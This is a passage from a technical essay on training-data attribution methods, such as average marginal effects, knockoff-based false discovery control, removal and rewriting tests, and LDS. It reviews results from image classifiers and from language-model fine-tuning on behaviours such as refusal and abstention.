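Image classifiers show strong redundancy in practice. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 50 images with a hidden mark among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, so that the classifier would give marked images a wrong label. They trained classifiers on random subsets of many sizes. Leaving out up to half of the data did not change the wrong prediction. Individual planted images mattered only in subsets containing about 10% to 50% of the data.

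One way to deal with redundancy is to remove whole groups of documents, defined by their content before anyone looks at the scores. Another is to remove 10, 20, 30 and then all 40 dated documents, and record at which point the answer fails. If removing the top ten has no effect but removing the full group does, the ten may still be genuine sources, but the answer does not depend on those ten in particular.

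### Many random subsets instead of one removal

Lin and colleagues took a different route, which uses every training run to measure every document. They define a document's average marginal effect (AME) as the mean change in the output when the document joins a random subset of the others:

$$\mathrm{AME}_i=\mathbb E_{S}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

Here $U(S)$ is the output of a model trained on $S$. To draw a subset, they choose an inclusion probability $p$ from several values and then include each document with probability $p$.

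Varying $p$ makes redundant documents visible. In the example with a threshold of five, a dated document changes the answer only if exactly four of the other 39 are present. This happens in about one in 6.7 million subsets when $p=0.5$, but in 21% of them when $p=0.1$. If $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the number of other dated documents present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 39, so each document has an AME of 1/40. This is its Shapley value, and the 40 values add up to the whole effect.

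The regression needs one variable per document, which records whether the document was in the subset:

$$X_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\sqrt v\,p}&\text{if included}\\[2mm]-\dfrac{1}{\sqrt v\,(1-p)}&\text{if not}\end{cases}\qquad v=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\right]$$

For a fixed $p$ of one half, each variable is +1 or −1. With this coding, each variable averages zero whatever the value of $p$, so the variables for different documents are uncorrelated, and the coefficient of document $i$ is $\mathrm{AME}_i/\sqrt v$. There are usually far more documents than trained models, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. Lin and colleagues use Lasso instead, which sets most coefficients to zero. If only $k$ of $N$ documents have an effect, the number of models needed grows in proportion to $k\log N$ rather than $N$.

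### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

A non-zero coefficient can still be noise, so Lin and colleagues add a fake twin, called a knockoff, for every document.

1. For each subset, draw a second set of inclusion decisions with the same $p$. These decide nothing about training. They only fill in the values of the knockoff variables.
2. Run the Lasso on the real variables, the knockoffs and indicators for the value of $p$ together. Call the coefficients $\hat\beta_i$ for the document and $\beta_i'$ for its knockoff.
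3. Compute $W_i=\max(\hat\beta_i,0)-\max(\beta_i',0)$. A large positive value means that the document predicts the output much better than its twin.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t$ at which the number of documents with $W_i\le-t$, divided by the number with $W_i\ge t$, is at most the tolerated rate $q$.
5. Select the documents with $W_i\ge t$.

The procedure works because a document with no effect is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its $W_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false discoveries. If 20 documents score above 0.02 and two score below −0.02, about two of the 20 are probably false discoveries.

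Knockoffs usually require a model of how the variables are distributed, which can be wrong. Here the researcher drew the subsets and knows the distribution exactly. The guarantee is slightly weaker than control of the false discovery rate, though. With $V$ false selections among $R$, it is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{V}{R+1/q}\right]\le q$$

At $q=10\%$, a procedure that always selected ten documents could satisfy this with an average of two false ones. A stricter version adds 1 to the number of negative values in step 4 and controls the exact rate, but at $q=10\%$ it cannot select fewer than ten documents.

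Lin and colleagues tested the method on examples they had planted, so they knew which ones it should select. Precision is the share of selected examples that were planted, and recall is the share of planted examples that the method selected. The numbers of models come from their budget formula.

| Data | Items (planted) | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small sample | 4,960 images (10) | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
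| CIFAR-10 | 49,970 images (20) | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images (50) | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwritten characters | 3,578 writers (10) | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 users (11) | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5,025 web sources (5) | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |

The last two rows come from fine-tuning the full model on each subset, which saved time over training from scratch. This is a different experiment because the full model was already trained on the examples that the subset leaves out.

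The precision is impressive, but planted examples are an easy case because a few causes produce a strong common effect. Nobody knows the true sources of ordinary predictions, so Lin and colleagues instead removed the images their method selected from part of ImageNet. This lowered the prediction's score significantly more than removing random images did.

For the invented corpus, the budget in the third row would mean about 12,750 models, so testing single documents in pretraining data would take far too much compute. Grouping also helps here. If the million documents came from 1,000 websites and five of these mattered, about 800 models would be enough. Lin and colleagues also show how to find the influential groups first and then the items within them, using the same trained models. On reviews from 300,000 users in 300 groups, this reached nearly 100% precision and 60% recall with 1,500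 models, while the ungrouped analysis found nothing with that many.

### Removing classes of images

In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the influence of whole classes of training images because they expected removing a class to have a more measurable effect than removing single images. They pretrained 7,540 image classifiers on random selections of ImageNet's classes and adapted each to other tasks, such as CIFAR-10. A class's influence on a test image is the average score for the correct label when the class was included, minus the average when it wasn't. They left out many classes at once because removing just one might change little. For example, ImageNet has over 100 breeds of dog, and removing one breed may change nothing, while removing all of them changes the features the model learns.

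They then ran the removal test ten times per setting. Removing the classes with the most positive influence reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more than removing random classes. Removing the most harmful classes raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%. The standard deviations between runs were 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the increase is about seven standard deviations, and ten runs were more than enough to detect it.

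The same ten runs were too few for other tasks. For recognising aircraft, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 36.9%, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. This p-value is optimistic because Jain and colleagues tried removing several different numbers of classes and reported the best result, which favours lucky runs.

### Removal tests on language models

The two most recent removal studies of language models both used fine-tuning data and found that removing influential examples often worked no better than removing random ones.

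In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 25,000 documents. They studied seven behaviours, including political leaning, bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of documents ranked highest using EK-FAC, a classifier, a language-model judge or internal states. This generally did no better than removing documents at random, except for refusal of harmful requests. Only about 50 of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 2,500 did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

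Their positive control shows that some of these methods can find a removable cause when one exists, so the behaviours themselves may explain the failure. Rosser and Lee suggest that the effect is spread over the whole dataset, or that the model had acquired the behaviours before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. In support of the second explanation, they found that most of the behaviours also appeared after fine-tuning on coding problems alone. In either case, no small set of fine-tuning documents is responsible for the behaviour, so any top-k list would fail the removal test.

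Training on coding problems did not produce refusal, so Rosser and Lee could also test the effect of adding documents. When they added the 25% of documents ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned. Adding documents tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behavior, while removing them tests whether they are necessary. Addition can therefore reveal the influence of documents whose removal changes little because others in the training set have the same effect.

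Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They ranked the examples by EK-FAC influence on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). Then they deleted or double-weighted the 1,600 examples ranked as most strongly promoting or suppressing abstention, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were unstable, did not reliably exceed those of random sets, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using 800 or 3,200 examples instead showed no consistent trend.

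They found the same for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, unlike Rosser and Lee. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, deleting the 1,600 strongest supporters of refusal lowered the safety score from 0.841 to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. The results may differ because they removed 2.5% of the data, while Rosser and Lee removed 10% or 25%. The selection method may also matter, since classifiers and language-model judges worked best for Rosser and Lee.

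### Rewriting the influential examples

Luo and colleagues got much larger effects by keeping the selected prompts and replacing the responses. They rewrote 1,600 responses as abstentions, and the table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
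| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential examples moved the rate by up to 21 points, compared with at most 5.5 for random examples. During training, the curves for influential examples also generally stayed outside the range of several random sets. Luo and colleagues don't report repeated seeds for the influential sets, so a small gap, such as the 1.8 points between opponents and random examples for Gemma, could be noise.

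These results show that influence scores can find training examples that teach a behaviour well once their responses are rewritten, but not that the original responses caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues say that rewriting isn't a test of the influence prediction. In three of the four models, the largest gain came from rewriting opponents, whose original responses worked against abstention. Similarly, if someone changed "1494" to "1506" in the ten listed documents and the retrained model answered "1506", that would show that the ten documents can teach a date, but the model could still have learned the original date from other documents.

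Luo and colleagues also compared the rankings of the four models. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5% of their bottom 1,600, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. A common topic could explain much of this overlap, since two random selections of 1,600 from the same 3,900 examples about unanswerable questions would share about 41%. The rankings were less consistent in sign than in topic, with 12.5% to 15.2% of Gemma's strongest opponents among the strongest supporters for each of the other models. Still, examples chosen with the smallest model's ranking were generally much better rewriting targets than random ones in the other three models.

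### Further training on the listed documents

It takes far less compute to leave the finished model as it is, train it a little more on the listed documents, and compare the change with that from random documents. Chang and colleagues used this test for TrackStar. *STRIDE* calls the difference in the query's average log-probability per token the lift:

$$\text{Lift}=\Delta\log p(\text{top }k)-\Delta\log p(k\text{ random})$$

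The method is a substitute for retraining on random subsets. For each subset, it learns a small correction to the frozen model's output that improves predictions on the subset's texts and changes other predictions as little as possible. It treats the correction's effect on the query as the subset's effect, then uses Lasso to recover scores for single documents. The training objective penalises corrections whose effects aren't additive, so the method assumes additivity and can't test it.

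The resulting scores had a higher LDS than those of any other method in the pretraining comparison, but the lift was close to zero.

| Parameters | LDS | Lift, top 10 | Lift, top 20 | Lift, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 0.158 | −0.0125 | −0.0064 | −0.0037 |
| 537 million | 0.179 | +0.0013 | −0.0027 | −0.0005 |
| 897 million | 0.160 | −0.0002 | −0.0040 | −0.0022 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.167 | −0.0025 | +0.0055 | −0.0013 |

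Under the printed formula, a negative lift means that the listed documents helped less than random ones, and ten of the twelve values are negative. The paper counts negative values as success, which would be correct if the formula used the loss. On either reading, nine of the twelve values amount to less than half a percent of a token's probability. Their small size alone proves little, because each comes from a single small training step and the table doesn't give the change from random documents for comparison. But the signs are mixed, and there are no error bars to show whether the values differ from zero.

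Further training also can't identify sources, because it measures what a document would add to the finished model, whether or not the model originally learned from it.

### How a good LDS can go with a poor top ten

Ten documents out of a million account for very little of the LDS, as the earlier example with scores of 30 showed. A formula for the correlation shows how far the LDS and the top ten can diverge. Suppose the true effects $e_i$ add up, each document enters a subset independently with the same probability, and averaging has removed the training noise. The correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is then

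$$r=\frac{\sum_i\tau_ie_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_ie_i^2}}$$

where $\tau_i$ are the influence scores. The LDS is the rank version of this and has nearly the same value when so many documents contribute.

Suppose the true effects in the invented corpus have a typical size of 1, and a method scores every document correctly except ten irrelevant ones, which it scores at 30 each. The top ten documents are then all irrelevant, but $r$ is still $1/\sqrt{1.009}$, or 0.996. The ten false scores could rise to 150 before $r$ fell to 0.90.

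Now suppose ten documents have true effects of 30, and a method scores these ten correctly but gives all the others random scores of typical size 1. The method identifies the top ten perfectly, but $r$ is only 0.009.

An LDS of 0.17 can therefore occur whether the list is useless or excellent, and retraining on more random subsets would only measure the LDS more precisely. To learn about the ten listed documents, a researcher has to vary those ten and keep the rest of the corpus fixed, as the removal test does.
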